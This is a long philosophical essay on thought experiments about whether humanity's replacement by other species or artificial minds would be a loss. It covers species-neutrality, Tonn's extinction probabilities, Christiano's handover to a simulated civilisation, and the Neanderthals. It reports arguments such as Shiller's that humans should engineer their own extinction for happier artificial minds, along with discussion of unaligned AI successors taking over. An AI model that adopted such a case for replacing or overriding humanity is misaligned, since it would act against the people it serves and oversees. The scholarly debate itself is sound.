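# Thought experiments on whether human survival matters if value continues

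## What the cases are meant to test

Philosophers have devised a small family of thought experiments to find out what, if anything, would be bad about the end of humanity if valuable lives continued without it. These cases are about replacement, in which the last human being dies but other beings live on, and their lives are as good as human lives have been, or better. These beings are humanity's successors, and they may be animals of another species or artificial minds. Replacement differs from extinction without replacement, in which the last human being dies and nobody ever thinks, makes music or enjoys a good life again.

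The ethics of human extinction is a young subject, which Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, attributes to two old beliefs that made such extinction seem impossible. The doctrine of the Great Chain of Being held that nature was a complete series from which no link could go missing, so no species could die out. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others disproved this in the early 1800s. Christian teaching also left no room for humanity to end with nothing after it.

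Much of the modern discussion starts from Derek Parfit's comparison, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit argued that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because killing the last 1% also prevents all future generations from existing. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people would live in the future if humanity lasted another ten million years. Other philosophers reply that nobody suffers from never having existed, so extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it brings.

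In a variant of the total war case, comparable beings inherit the Earth and live those trillions of lives. This changes nothing for someone who thought the war was bad only because of the deaths, but someone who agreed with Parfit loses the main reason for thinking total war so much worse, unless it mattered that the lives be human.

### Species-neutrality

Species-neutrality is the view that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which kind of being lives the valuable lives. For each human life in one outcome, the other must contain a successor's life of the same length and welfare (how well a life goes for the one who lives it). If knowledge, art or justice has value beyond the welfare it brings, the outcomes must match in those too.

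Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, comes close to this view. She argues that replacing *Homo sapiens* with enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligence or a mutated competitor species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the newcomers had the properties that made humans special. She takes these to be intelligence and sentience. She adds that even an insentient machine that drove humanity extinct need not have caused an existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare.

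She also limits what counts as a replacement case. If an alien civilisation would flourish far away whatever happens on Earth, its good lives appear on both sides of the comparison, so they do nothing to offset the loss of life here. A replacement case needs successors who would not have existed, or would have been fewer, if humanity had survived.

The definition's use of "equally good" rather than merely "neither is better" also matters. Suppose everyone has welfare 10 in a human future H and in a successor future S, while in S+ the same successors have welfare 12. Species-neutrality makes H and S equally good. S+ is better than S, since every successor gains and nobody loses. Anything better than one of two equally good outcomes is also better than the other, so S+ is better than H. A person who agrees that an equally happy species in our place would be no loss is therefore close to agreeing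 that a happier one would be an improvement.

Whether one can avoid the conclusion depends on one's theory of population value, the rule for ranking outcomes in which different beings, or different numbers of them, exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, so one cannot avoid the conclusion. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. No one in H exists in S or S+, so a defender of this view can deny that either H or S is better than the other without accepting that they are equal, which blocks the step to S+.

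All of this concerns outcomes. A stronger form of species-neutrality concerns attitudes and holds that nobody has reason to prefer the human outcome to its successor twin. The two claims are easy to confuse, but someone can have reason to prefer an outcome that is no better than the alternative. A mother can hope that her daughter wins a scholarship over an equally deserving stranger without thinking that the world will be better for it. Her reason is partial, meaning that it comes from her own ties and a stranger need not share it. Human beings might have a similar reason to want humanity to continue. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, adopts the British philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us, which leaves room for such reasons. If they exist, the claim about attitudes is false, but the claim about outcomes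 may still be true. So a reader who says "I would be sorry to see us go" has so far given evidence only against the claim about attitudes. The sorrow would count against the claim about outcomes only if it were a response to some value that the successors' world lacks, and it is hard to tell by introspection whether it is such a response or an attachment.

### Judging the outcome and judging the act

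An outcome verdict is a judgement about how good or bad a state of affairs is. An act verdict is a judgement about whether it is permissible to bring it about. An act can be wrong without making the outcome worse, or permissible despite making it worse. Poisoning everyone alive so that equally happy successors could have the planet would be monstrous, even if the two futures were equally good. And many people think a couple may decline to have children even when a child would have made the world a little better.

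Derek Shiller concludes, in a line Finneron-Burns quotes, that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" for the sake of artificial minds with better lives. This is a judgment about what we should do, and a reader could reject it while granting that the resulting world would be better. Moving from that grant to Shiller's conclusion takes a further premise about what we owe to the world's total good, which philosophers who accept species-neutrality need not accept. Someone who says "no" to a replacement case may therefore be rejecting only the act, or also the claim that the resulting world would be better.

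### Holding value fixed

The cases work roughly like experiments: they keep the amount of value the same and change who bears it, to test whether the verdict changes. Moral philosophers have long argued from matched pairs like these. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) recounts the most famous pair, which James Rachels devised to test whether killing is in itself worse than letting die. In one case, a man sets out to drown his cousin and does so. In the other, a man sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning, and lets him die. Neither man's conduct seems morally worse, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not in itself matter morally in euthanasia either.

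Shelly Kagan objected that arguments like this covertly assume that value is additive, meaning that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. If it is, a feature that adds nothing in one pair adds nothing anywhere. Otherwise, a feature can make no difference in one setting but matter in another, much as a knife is more useful once there is a fork. The importance of the assumption is itself disputed, and Brown argues that it matters for material objects and their parts but not for propositions. Kagan's objection also applies to replacement. Perhaps nothing is lost if a different species lives good lives on Earth from the start, but something might still be lost if it takes over after thousands of years of human history, because that also cuts short what human beings had begun. One matched pair cannot rule this out, which is a reason to use several.

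Hardly any case changes only the bearer of value. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which a species disappears, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. A good test of species-neutrality would vary the condition and keep the process the same. If aliens exterminate humanity and then flourish here, the kind of being has changed, but eight billion people have also died, and a reader who recoils may be reacting to the deaths. If instead the last human generation lives to old age and has no children, nobody is killed, but it matters whether those people chose childlessness or were sterilised by somebody else. Even if they all chose it freely, a reader may still doubt that the successors will be as happy as described.

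That last doubt is hard to remove by instruction. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies, with 968 participants, of trolley-type dilemmas, in which an act harms some people and spares others. Even when told explicitly that an action would have a given result, people substituted their own estimates of what would happen, and those estimates influenced their moral judgements. It is harder to believe that a machine is conscious and enjoys its existence more than we enjoy ours than to believe that a runaway trolley will kill five people, so one would expect the same substitution in the replacement cases, and probably more of it. Some people who reject a handover to happier minds may be rejecting the risk that those minds would not be happy, or even conscious, although the case was meant to exclude that risk.

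### Who counts as humanity

The phrase "the end of humanity" is ambiguous. Torres notes that most people understand human extinction as the complete and permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Several of the philosophers who have written most about the danger define "humanity" more broadly, and Finneron-Burns collects the main examples. Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", arguing that we have no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we value. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), says that if we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", his use of the term should include them.

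Both extensions are large, and they differ. Read literally, Bostrom's definition covers thinking machines built on Earth and any intelligent species that evolved here without our help, but it excludes visitors from another planet, however like us they are. Ord's covers the machines if they can respond to moral reasons, but apparently not the other Earth species, since we would not have given rise to it.

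A wider definition is appealing because the species could survive without the things people value about it. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without science, art or complex language, and many people would say that humanity had not survived. She would herself include human bodies in the definition, alongside reason, culture and flourishing. But anyone who wants to test species-neutrality needs "humanity" to mean the species. If artificial minds count as part of humanity, then humanity lives on in a world they have taken over, and the question of whether its end would be bad does not arise. Torres points out that two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve our species and the other would be glad to see a superior one replace it.

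### The four cases

In the simplest case, humans never evolve, and another intelligent species evolves on Earth instead and has lives as good as ours. Humanity does not end in this case because it never begins, and no one is displaced.

The Neanderthals disappeared in prehistory, and *Homo sapiens* has had the planet since. The Neanderthal case, in which we are the successors this time, is meant to test whether we think the world is worse for the change.

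Williams imagined benevolent aliens who come to know us well and conclude that it would be better to manage or remove us. He asked whether siding with humanity against the aliens would be mere prejudice.

Shiller defends a handover in which humans bring about their own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to artificial minds. The handover is painless, and the artificial minds have much better lives than humans do.

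| Case | Do existing humans die because of it? | Do they consent? | Do the successors descend from us? | Do the successors fare better than we do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another species evolves instead | No; there never are any | Does not arise | No | No; equally well, by stipulation |
| Neanderthals (for "humans" and "us", read "Neanderthals") | They died out; the causes are in dispute | No | Only in small part, through interbreeding | Unknown |
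| Benevolent aliens | Perhaps, if the aliens remove humanity; no, if they only manage it | Not assumed | No | Left open |
| Painless handover | No, if the last generation lives out its life | Depends on the version | Not biologically; humans make them | Yes, much better |

No two cases in the table differ in only one feature. In the handover, there are people with something to lose, somebody decides, and the successors are artificial and happier than humans. Someone who is appalled by the handover but untroubled by another species evolving instead might be responding to any of these differences. To find out which, one can change the cases so that they differ in fewer ways and ask the same person again. For instance, the artificial minds could be no happier than humans, or the other species could evolve only after a last human generation has died of old age.

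## If another intelligent species had evolved on Earth instead

In the pure version of this case, humans never appear. Another species, perhaps descended from raccoons or octopuses, becomes intelligent in our place and develops science, art, love and justice to the same degree that we have. Over its whole history it has as many members as humanity ever will, and their lives are as long and go as well as ours.

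The usual accounts of why humanity matters give little reason to think that a world where another intelligent species had evolved instead would be worse than ours. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational entities, but the other species would be all of those things too. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* considers the argument that a universe with humans contains more value because humans value things in it, such as the beauty of Saturn's rings, but the other species would also value such things. Someone who still prefers our world must care about human DNA or ancestry for its own sake. The Canadian Philosophical Association's *species identity* makes that preference look unattractive by imagining selfish, aggressive creatures with a lot of human DNA and suggesting that we think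 twice before leaving them a habitable planet.

In a reply to Tabarrok's *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022), Geoffrey Miller suggests that each intelligent species may have kinds of experience that no other species can have, in which case we are not entirely replaceable. But another species that evolved in our place would also have experiences that our world lacks, so uniqueness alone favours neither species.

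A defender of a person-affecting view can refuse to rank the two worlds at all, so it does not follow that they are equally good. Heyd (2023) gives a reason for refusing. He holds that all value depends on the existence of valuers, meaning human beings, and that without them it makes no sense to ask what the world is worth.

It is easier to settle whether the case involves a wrong. Natural selection is not an agent, so there is no act to judge. If, as BMJ's *A world without us* (2021) argues, coming into existence makes nobody better or worse off than before, the humans who might have lived are not victims. Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones that come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. If humans never evolve, there are no such generations, so nobody's attachments or projects are cut short.

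We may still be glad that humans evolved rather than another intelligent species, but that gladness is partial to our own kind, like a mother's hope that her daughter will win a scholarship. A philosopher descended from raccoons would be just as glad that their own species had evolved. If that philosopher and a human one each took their gladness as evidence that their own world was the better one, at least one of them would be mistaken, so gladness is poor evidence about which world is better.

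A reader who answers "no loss" may mean only that nobody loses anything, which is equally true of an Earth where no intelligent species ever evolves. So the reader should also be asked about that empty Earth. A reader who thinks it no worse than ours is probably responding to the absence of victims, and the answer tells us little about species. If the reader regrets the empty Earth but not the raccoons' Earth, the answers support species-neutrality, because both Earths lack humans and only the empty one lacks good lives.

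Even then, according to Kagan's objection, the verdict may not apply to the end of an existing humanity. Few people regret a cathedral that medieval masons never began, but many would object to pulling one down to build another just as beautiful. The verdict also depends heavily on the words "to the same degree". A reader who imagines the other species as humans with different bodies but the same jokes and law courts has tested only whether anatomy and ancestry matter. If the other species' love and justice were very unlike ours, it would be unclear by what measure they equalled ours.

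### If humans die out first

In a second version, humans die out and other species continue to evolve. Unless we stipulate that another intelligent species will appear, we now have to ask how likely that is.

Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, asked whether our extinction could be the best thing for life on Earth. His standard was whether that life would reach a new home outside the solar system before the Sun makes this one uninhabitable, which he thought would take intelligence. His comparison uses three probabilities:

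- *h*, the chance that humans avoid extinction and get Earth's life to a new home;
- *q*, the chance that a new intelligent species evolves if humans die out;
- *s*, the chance that this new species, once it exists, succeeds at the same task.

Human extinction would improve life's chance of reaching a new home only if *q* × *s* is greater than *h*, where *q* is the chance that another intelligent species evolves, *s* is its chance of success and *h* is ours. Suppose *h* is 0.5, *q* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.5. Life then has a 0.15 chance if we die out and a 0.5 chance if we do not. Even if *s* were 1, the chance after our extinction would be only 0.3. If *h* were 0.1, the new species would need a better than one in three chance of success, over three times ours. Tonn thought such confidence very hard to justify, since a new species could as easily be worse than us as better. If *s* equals *h*,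 extinction lowers life's chances whenever *q* is below 1.

If anything, the comparison understates how much extinction now would reduce the chance of success, because another species might still evolve if humans survive for now but fail later. With the same numbers, this would raise the chance of success if humans survive for now from 0.5 to as much as 0.575, although a late failure would leave the next species less time and perhaps fewer resources.

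Tonn's argument does not assume that humans are special. He uses "*H. sapiens*" to cover any species that succeeds ours, including engineered "transhumans", and says that what matters for his purpose is that intelligent life does not become extinct. If we value a lasting future at 100 whichever species lives it, human survival has an expected value of 50, and extinction followed by a chance of re-evolution has an expected value of 15. The difference of 35 comes entirely from the risk that no successful species follows us, so someone can find human extinction terrible and still be species-neutral. If we let the two futures differ in value, the new species' future would have to be worth more than 333, over three times as much as ours, for extinction to have the higher expected value.

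Parfit's two nuclear wars differ less in how bad they are if comparable beings follow us. Tabarrok suggests that a primate or an octopus might take our place on Earth, and that a delay of ten million years would hardly matter. He is right about the delay if the biosphere has a billion years or more left, since ten million years is at most 1% of that. But with the numbers above, the loss from total extinction is still 35 units, or 70% of the 50 units that would be lost if nothing could follow us. The difference between the wars disappears only if a successor is nearly certain and about as likely to last as we are.

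### How likely is a second intelligent species?

Tonn's *Distant futures and the environment* (2002) assumed that suitable intelligence was unlikely to evolve again, and the 2007 paper cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that intelligent life was an unlikely accident. Much of the scientific argument about this goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years. Nothing obvious ties the pace of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so this looked like a coincidence. Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. He preferred the second explanation and concluded that our evolution had included at least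 one "hard step", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, but that may not mean it was improbable, as many people infer. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace, or the first lineage to succeed may have shut out the rest by filling the niche or changing the environment.

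Mills and colleagues also explain why humans evolved so late. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago, so the Earth could not have supported us for roughly the first nine-tenths of its history. They offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, though they do not claim to have refuted it. Their alternative predicts that signs of life, and eventually of technology, will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

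Most of this dispute matters less for a species that comes after us than for life on other planets. As long as some animals outlive us, life, photosynthesis, complex cells and animals do not have to evolve again, and only the last of the five steps, human-like intelligence, remains. Some evidence about that step is encouraging. Crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses are intelligent although their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm. Mills and colleagues also suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, perhaps including the Neanderthals, before humans took over the niche. If so, our extinction would free that niche. There is probably enough time, too. By the estimates they cite, the biosphere, or at least its land plants, has another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, at least twice as long as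 humans took to appear once there was enough oxygen for them. But our single case is a weak guide to how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, because there is no one to measure the time on planets where it hasn't evolved.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, are less hopeful about that last step. They argue that the two really difficult thresholds are the genetic code and symbolic language. In both, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to emerge together and become stable before noise or competition destroys them. A species that evolved after us would inherit the genetic code but would still have to cross the language threshold. The argument is a conjecture, supported by a game-theoretic analysis. If it is right, clever animals such as crows might never give rise to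 an intelligence comparable to ours.

Nobody has measured *q*. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) finds odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely emerges, which it describes as a weak preference. Those odds concern how life develops from its beginning, so they are little guide to a world that already has primates and crows. The cause of our extinction would also matter a great deal. A virus that killed only humans would leave those animals alive, whereas Tonn imagined a disaster that killed most animal species and left intelligence to evolve again from bacteria. The figure of 0.3 is a guess. A different guess would change how much would be lost through extinction, but it would not make extinction preferable as long as the new species is no more likely to succeed than we are.

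### Would their future be worth as much?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that a non-human civilisation might arise in the hundreds of millions of years left on Earth and settle space. They expect its future to be worth less than ours, because the values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. Their model multiplies the human ratio of good to bad by a number *r* between 0 and 1 to get the other civilisation's ratio. A second number, also between 0 and 1, scales down the total amount of good and bad.

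Suppose a human future would contain 90 units of good and 30 of bad, for a net value of 60. If the other species' future has the same total and *r* is one half, it contains 72 units of good and 48 of bad, for a net value of 24. If *r* is one fifth, it contains 45 of good and 75 of bad, for a net value of −30, which is worse than an empty universe. An optimist about humanity might find the prospect of another species consoling or alarming, depending on *r*. A pessimist, who thinks a human future would contain more bad than good, must on these assumptions expect the other species to have an even worse ratio. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that pessimists should become less inclined to think human extinction would be good.

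If *r* is below 1 because the other species would probably be crueller than we are, a species-neutral person can agree that its future would be worse, since the two outcomes differ in value. That doesn't apply if *r* is low only because the species would value things that do not appeal to human brains. Several people who read a draft of the article said that they expected their considered values not to depend on anything specifically human, so they have no reason of this second kind to put *r* below 1.

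The same disagreement came up in the discussion of Tabarrok. David Mathers argued that humans are more likely than aliens to produce what we consider high value, because our idea of high value is a human one. A commenter called Arepo replied that if there are moral truths to discover, aliens are as likely to discover them as we are, and that if values are arbitrary, our own descendants won't keep ours for billions of years either. The second half of that reply seems hasty, since descendants who start with our values and drift may stay closer to them than aliens who never shared them. But Arepo is right that our descendants could be human without sharing our values.

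### A civilisation that evolves in a simulation

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version in which another civilisation evolves while we are still here and we decide whether it takes over. We run a simulation of Earth, restarting it as often as necessary, until evolution inside it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. We then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Christiano called this strategy implausible, but used it to ask whether an AI could be a good successor without being "aligned", by which he meant trying to do what its human operators want.

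Christiano's test for a good successor involves a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. A successor is good if he would rather hand over the world to it than take the gamble. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned future is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a successor passes if its future is worth more than 90. This is slightly less demanding than species-neutrality, which requires the successor's future to be equally good. Christiano was thinking mostly about who gets the rest of the universe and set aside what would happen to people on Earth, so his case involves replacement only if we add that humanity ends.

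Christiano's argument for the handover begins with the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would have wanted their help if their positions were reversed, and he has similar intuitions about aliens. We have power over the simulated civilisation only because we got here first. If it came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as ours, he would find the argument for giving it control extremely compelling when the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, receive another from whoever was simulating it, and avoid the 10% risk.

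Selfish civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their old one. Christiano therefore proposed that we test the simulated beings first, and hand over control only to those who would do the same for others. He added that we have little reason to be sure we are the ones running the test.

One critic replied that anyone who would choose these beings over a 10% risk of extinction must be hoping that they will share our values. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* is similarly cautious, and advises against trying to produce AI by a process more like evolution. Christiano could accept much of the critic's point. A civilisation with its own loves and projects is not trying to do what we want, so it is not aligned in his sense, even if we would approve of everything it did. The critic's reply also doesn't refute species-neutrality, because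 we can require successors to be kind and fair without requiring them to be human.

The exchange of worlds raises another problem for using this case as evidence. If we hand over our world because we expect to receive another, we can make that bargain without believing that the strangers' future is as good as our own. The golden rule might instead express direct concern for the strangers, and then our willingness to hand over our world would be better evidence of what we value. Christiano said that his intuition came before any distinction between these two motives.

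He would still prefer aligned AI to a successor that was probably good, because aligned AI would let us keep thinking before we made an irreversible choice. He guessed that the value of unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms could recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building it, though he thought further reflection might reduce this to zero or raise it above 90%.

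## The replacement of the Neanderthals

The replacement of the Neanderthals involved displacing an existing population, whereas nobody is displaced if another species evolves instead of us. Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans arrived from Africa, and they disappeared within a few thousand years. Many people know this and don't regret it. Some writers infer that humanity's own replacement need not be regrettable either.

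### What happened

The Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago. Modern humans had reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, 2024), so the two groups overlapped there for at least 5,000 years. They also had children together. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and traced the vast majority of their Neanderthal DNA to one long period of interbreeding, from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago. Sümer and colleagues, who studied the remains of people who lived in Germany and Czechia about 45,000 years ago, date the interbreeding to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa still carry some of this DNA. It makes up 2–3% of their genomes according to Sümer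 and colleagues, and 1–2% according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024).

Nearly all the evidence of this mixing comes from modern humans. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA, and none of them had a recent modern human ancestor. Yet all 13 genomes of modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal DNA. Perhaps the children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans, or the mixing affected only a few local groups of Neanderthals.

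Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals died out. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the explanations into four compatible groups: demographic effects, a changing environment, competition with modern humans, and absorption through interbreeding. The Neanderthal population was always small, with estimates in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* ranging from 5,000 to 150,000 across their whole range. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018) adds a distinction that matters for the ethics. Modern humans may have had some advantage in surviving and reproducing, or they may have taken over by drift, that is, by chance alone.

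Slow genetic decline now looks like a poor explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance, since Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful mutations from early to late Neanderthals. There is also little evidence of a war with modern humans. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* describes proposals of direct confrontation as unsubstantiated, but adds that the presence of modern humans alone may have kept Neanderthals out of the best habitats.

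### Why it is not a clean replacement

It isn't certain that Neanderthals and modern humans were separate species. Under the biological species concept, populations that interbreed successfully when they meet belong to the same species. *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens, not a different species* (2026), a post on the biologist's blog Why Evolution Is True, counts the Neanderthals as human on those grounds. But Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern of Neanderthal ancestry across Europe partly to strong reproductive isolation between the two groups, based on simulations in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*.

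If the Neanderthals were human, their replacement was a case of one human population replacing another, as has happened at other times. The people from Germany and Czechia whom Sümer and colleagues studied were modern humans from a population of about 300, and they seem to have contributed no ancestry to later populations. A reader who is moved by the end of the Neanderthals but not by the end of this group may be responding to the loss of a kind of being, since the lives in the smaller group presumably mattered just as much.

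The case also only partly meets Greaves's condition that the successors would not have existed, or would have been fewer, without the replacement. Modern humans already lived in Africa, and their population would still have been large if the Neanderthals had kept Eurasia. Only the additional people who could live in Eurasia because the Neanderthals were gone can make up for the loss.

The two populations also differ in size. A species that now has eight billion members replaced at most 150,000 Neanderthals. A believer in the total view could call that an enormous improvement even if each Neanderthal life was worth as much as one of ours. But nobody knows how many Neanderthals there would be today if they had lived without us for the last 40,000 years.

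### Three different questions

Someone who asks whether the Neanderthals' disappearance was bad may be asking whether the world is worse because we replaced them. The answer depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a world with Neanderthals instead of us, the question is about species-neutrality. If it is a world with both, a reader may well think we have lost something, such as the chance to know another kind of mind, without wishing the Neanderthals were here in our place.

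Species-neutrality implies that it would have been no worse if the Neanderthals had replaced us, provided that their descendants had lived equally good lives in equal numbers. Anyone who thinks that nothing was lost when we replaced them, but that the reverse would have been a disaster, needs to explain what our lives contain that theirs would have lacked. Without an explanation, the difference in judgment looks like loyalty to our own group.

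A separate question is what a Neanderthal who foresaw the change had reason to want. If she learned, 42,000 years ago, that strangers would have the whole continent in a few thousand years and would live there as happily as Neanderthals ever did, she might still want her own people to last, because they were hers and she hoped they would go on telling her family's stories. This is a reason of partiality, since it depends on her ties to them.

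### The parity argument

The argument from the Neanderthals to us has a simple form:

1. The world lost nothing of value when modern humans replaced the Neanderthals.
2. If beings at least as good as us replaced humanity, that would be similar in every way that matters.
3. So the world would lose nothing of value then either.

In *Should We Care About The Preservation Of Our Species?* (2015), an essay for American public radio, the philosopher Joshua Glasgow argues that individuals matter and that species, considered in themselves, do not. To connect the replacement of the Neanderthals with replacement by machines, he imagines an intermediate species, *Homo clooneyus*. Mutants with attractive and advantageous traits appear among us, we admire them and have children with them, and eventually ordinary humans lose interest in reproducing. The last two ordinary humans die happy, knowing that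 something better has followed them. Glasgow finds nothing objectionable in this, and he argues that the only necessary difference between the mutants and artificial minds is that artificial minds come from a laboratory. He adds that humans who radically enhanced themselves might still belong to our species but be less like us than the machines were.

People in debates about AI also use the Neanderthals to predict whether a more capable newcomer would displace us. Glasgow asks instead whether that would be bad.

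Someone might accept that nothing was lost because Neanderthal lives were as good as ours, or because their lives were poorer and better ones took their place. These reasons support different conclusions, since the second shows at most that our replacement by our betters would be no loss. It does not show whether our replacement by equals would be a loss. Glasgow leans towards the view that Neanderthal lives were as good as ours, noting that Neanderthals shared almost all our genetic material, used tools, could presumably feel pain and may have been self-conscious.

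The archaeology doesn't settle how good Neanderthals' lives were. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report signs of deliberate burial at one Belgian site, though some researchers question them, and signs of cannibalism at another. Modern humans have done both, and neither practice shows how well a life went. Our survival doesn't show that our lives were better than theirs either, because if the drift models are right, we may have survived by luck.

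The comparison with machines may also fail because of interbreeding. If modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals, then the Neanderthals have billions of living descendants, whereas humanity might leave none among artificial minds. Someone who thinks that descent matters can therefore accept that little was lost 40,000 years ago but deny that the same would be true if machines replaced us. To test whether descent explains this judgment about the Neanderthals, one can imagine that no child of a mixed couple had survived but that everything else had happened as it did. Most readers would probably be no sorrier about the Neanderthals than they are now. If so, they were not reassured by the 1–3% of DNA that many people inherit from Neanderthals, though descent might matter more to someone deciding the future of their own family.

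The harm done along the way is the easiest difference to underestimate. Suppose that 50,000 Neanderthals dwindled to none over 5,000 years, or roughly 200 generations. On average, each generation would have been only about 5% smaller than the one before. Such a decline could happen without a massacre, and perhaps without anyone noticing. A takeover that killed eight billion people in a year would do far more harm. Glasgow agrees that a violent replacement would be terrible and restricts his conclusion to peaceful ones.

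Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) puts more weight on the use of force. It compares the case to colonial America, where it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. The essay explains this by people's rights to life, liberty and property, and is most open to AI successors that do not want to replace humans by force. This is a serious objection to many ways of replacing humans, but not to the parity argument, which is about outcomes.

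### The view from the winning side

Glasgow offers little support for the claim that nothing was lost when we replaced the Neanderthals. He answers the question of whether anything was lost with "presumably" no, and adds, "I, for one, am happy that we are here instead of them." Just before this, he distinguishes whether we would enjoy a world with Neanderthals from whether their extinction was bad in itself, and his happiness bears on the first question. Like the raccoon philosopher's gladness, it is also what we would expect from any member of the surviving species.

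Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, explains that which people come to exist depends on who meets whom and when, so almost any large change in the past would have produced a different population. Adams's own parents would probably never have met without the First World War. The further back one goes, the larger the share of past evils on which one's existence depends, and Adams (2006) noted that anyone who accepts Darwin must apply the point to every human generation. If the Neanderthals had kept Eurasia, almost certainly nobody now alive would have been born, so everyone who can be asked about their disappearance owes their life to it.

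Adams also argues that a preference can be reasonable afterwards without having been reasonable beforehand. Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, might have had a happier life without her illness. But that life would have contained almost none of the friendships and projects she came to love, so Adams thinks that as an adult she had no reason to wish for it. This doesn't mean that a doctor who could have prevented the illness should have allowed it.

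Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, takes this further. To affirm something, in Wallace's sense, is to prefer, all things considered, that it had not been otherwise, and regret is the opposite preference. A girl who was wrong to conceive a child so young may later love the child too much to regret her decision, but the decision was still wrong. Wallace thinks that affirmation extends from the people and projects we love to whatever was historically necessary for them. He calls this the "affirmation dynamic" and concludes that, for all we know, it commits us to affirming atrocities.

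If Wallace is right, parents today are committed to affirming the disappearance of the Neanderthals, and would be even if it had been the worst thing that ever happened. Their affirmation is therefore no evidence of whether it was bad. A reviewer of Wallace's *The View from Here* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts that affirmation extends so far, and is surprised at how little Wallace does to defend the claim. But if it doesn't, we can be glad that our children exist without taking any view of the Neanderthals' disappearance, so our gladness is still no evidence that nothing was lost. Status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already the case, may also distort our judgment of the loss.

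None of this shows that something was lost, but it does mean that we need a case in which we have no stake. Suppose that on a distant planet, one intelligent species peacefully replaced another a million years ago. The two lived equally good lives in equal numbers, and both have since died out. No reader owes their existence to either species. If someone sees no loss in that replacement, their judgment is better evidence for species-neutrality than the same judgment about the Neanderthals.

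### What a Neanderthal could reasonably want

Adams did not think that being glad about the past should make us welcome our own successors. He wrote that he would "quite strongly prefer" the preservation of the human race to its eventual replacement by "a more excellent species", and that he did not think less of himself for it. He compared this to wanting Welsh culture to continue even though something more excellent could grow in its place. Because Adams allows that the successors might be better, his preference does not count against species-neutrality about outcomes. A Neanderthal with the same outlook would have wanted the Neanderthals to continue, and would have been no more mistaken than Adams.

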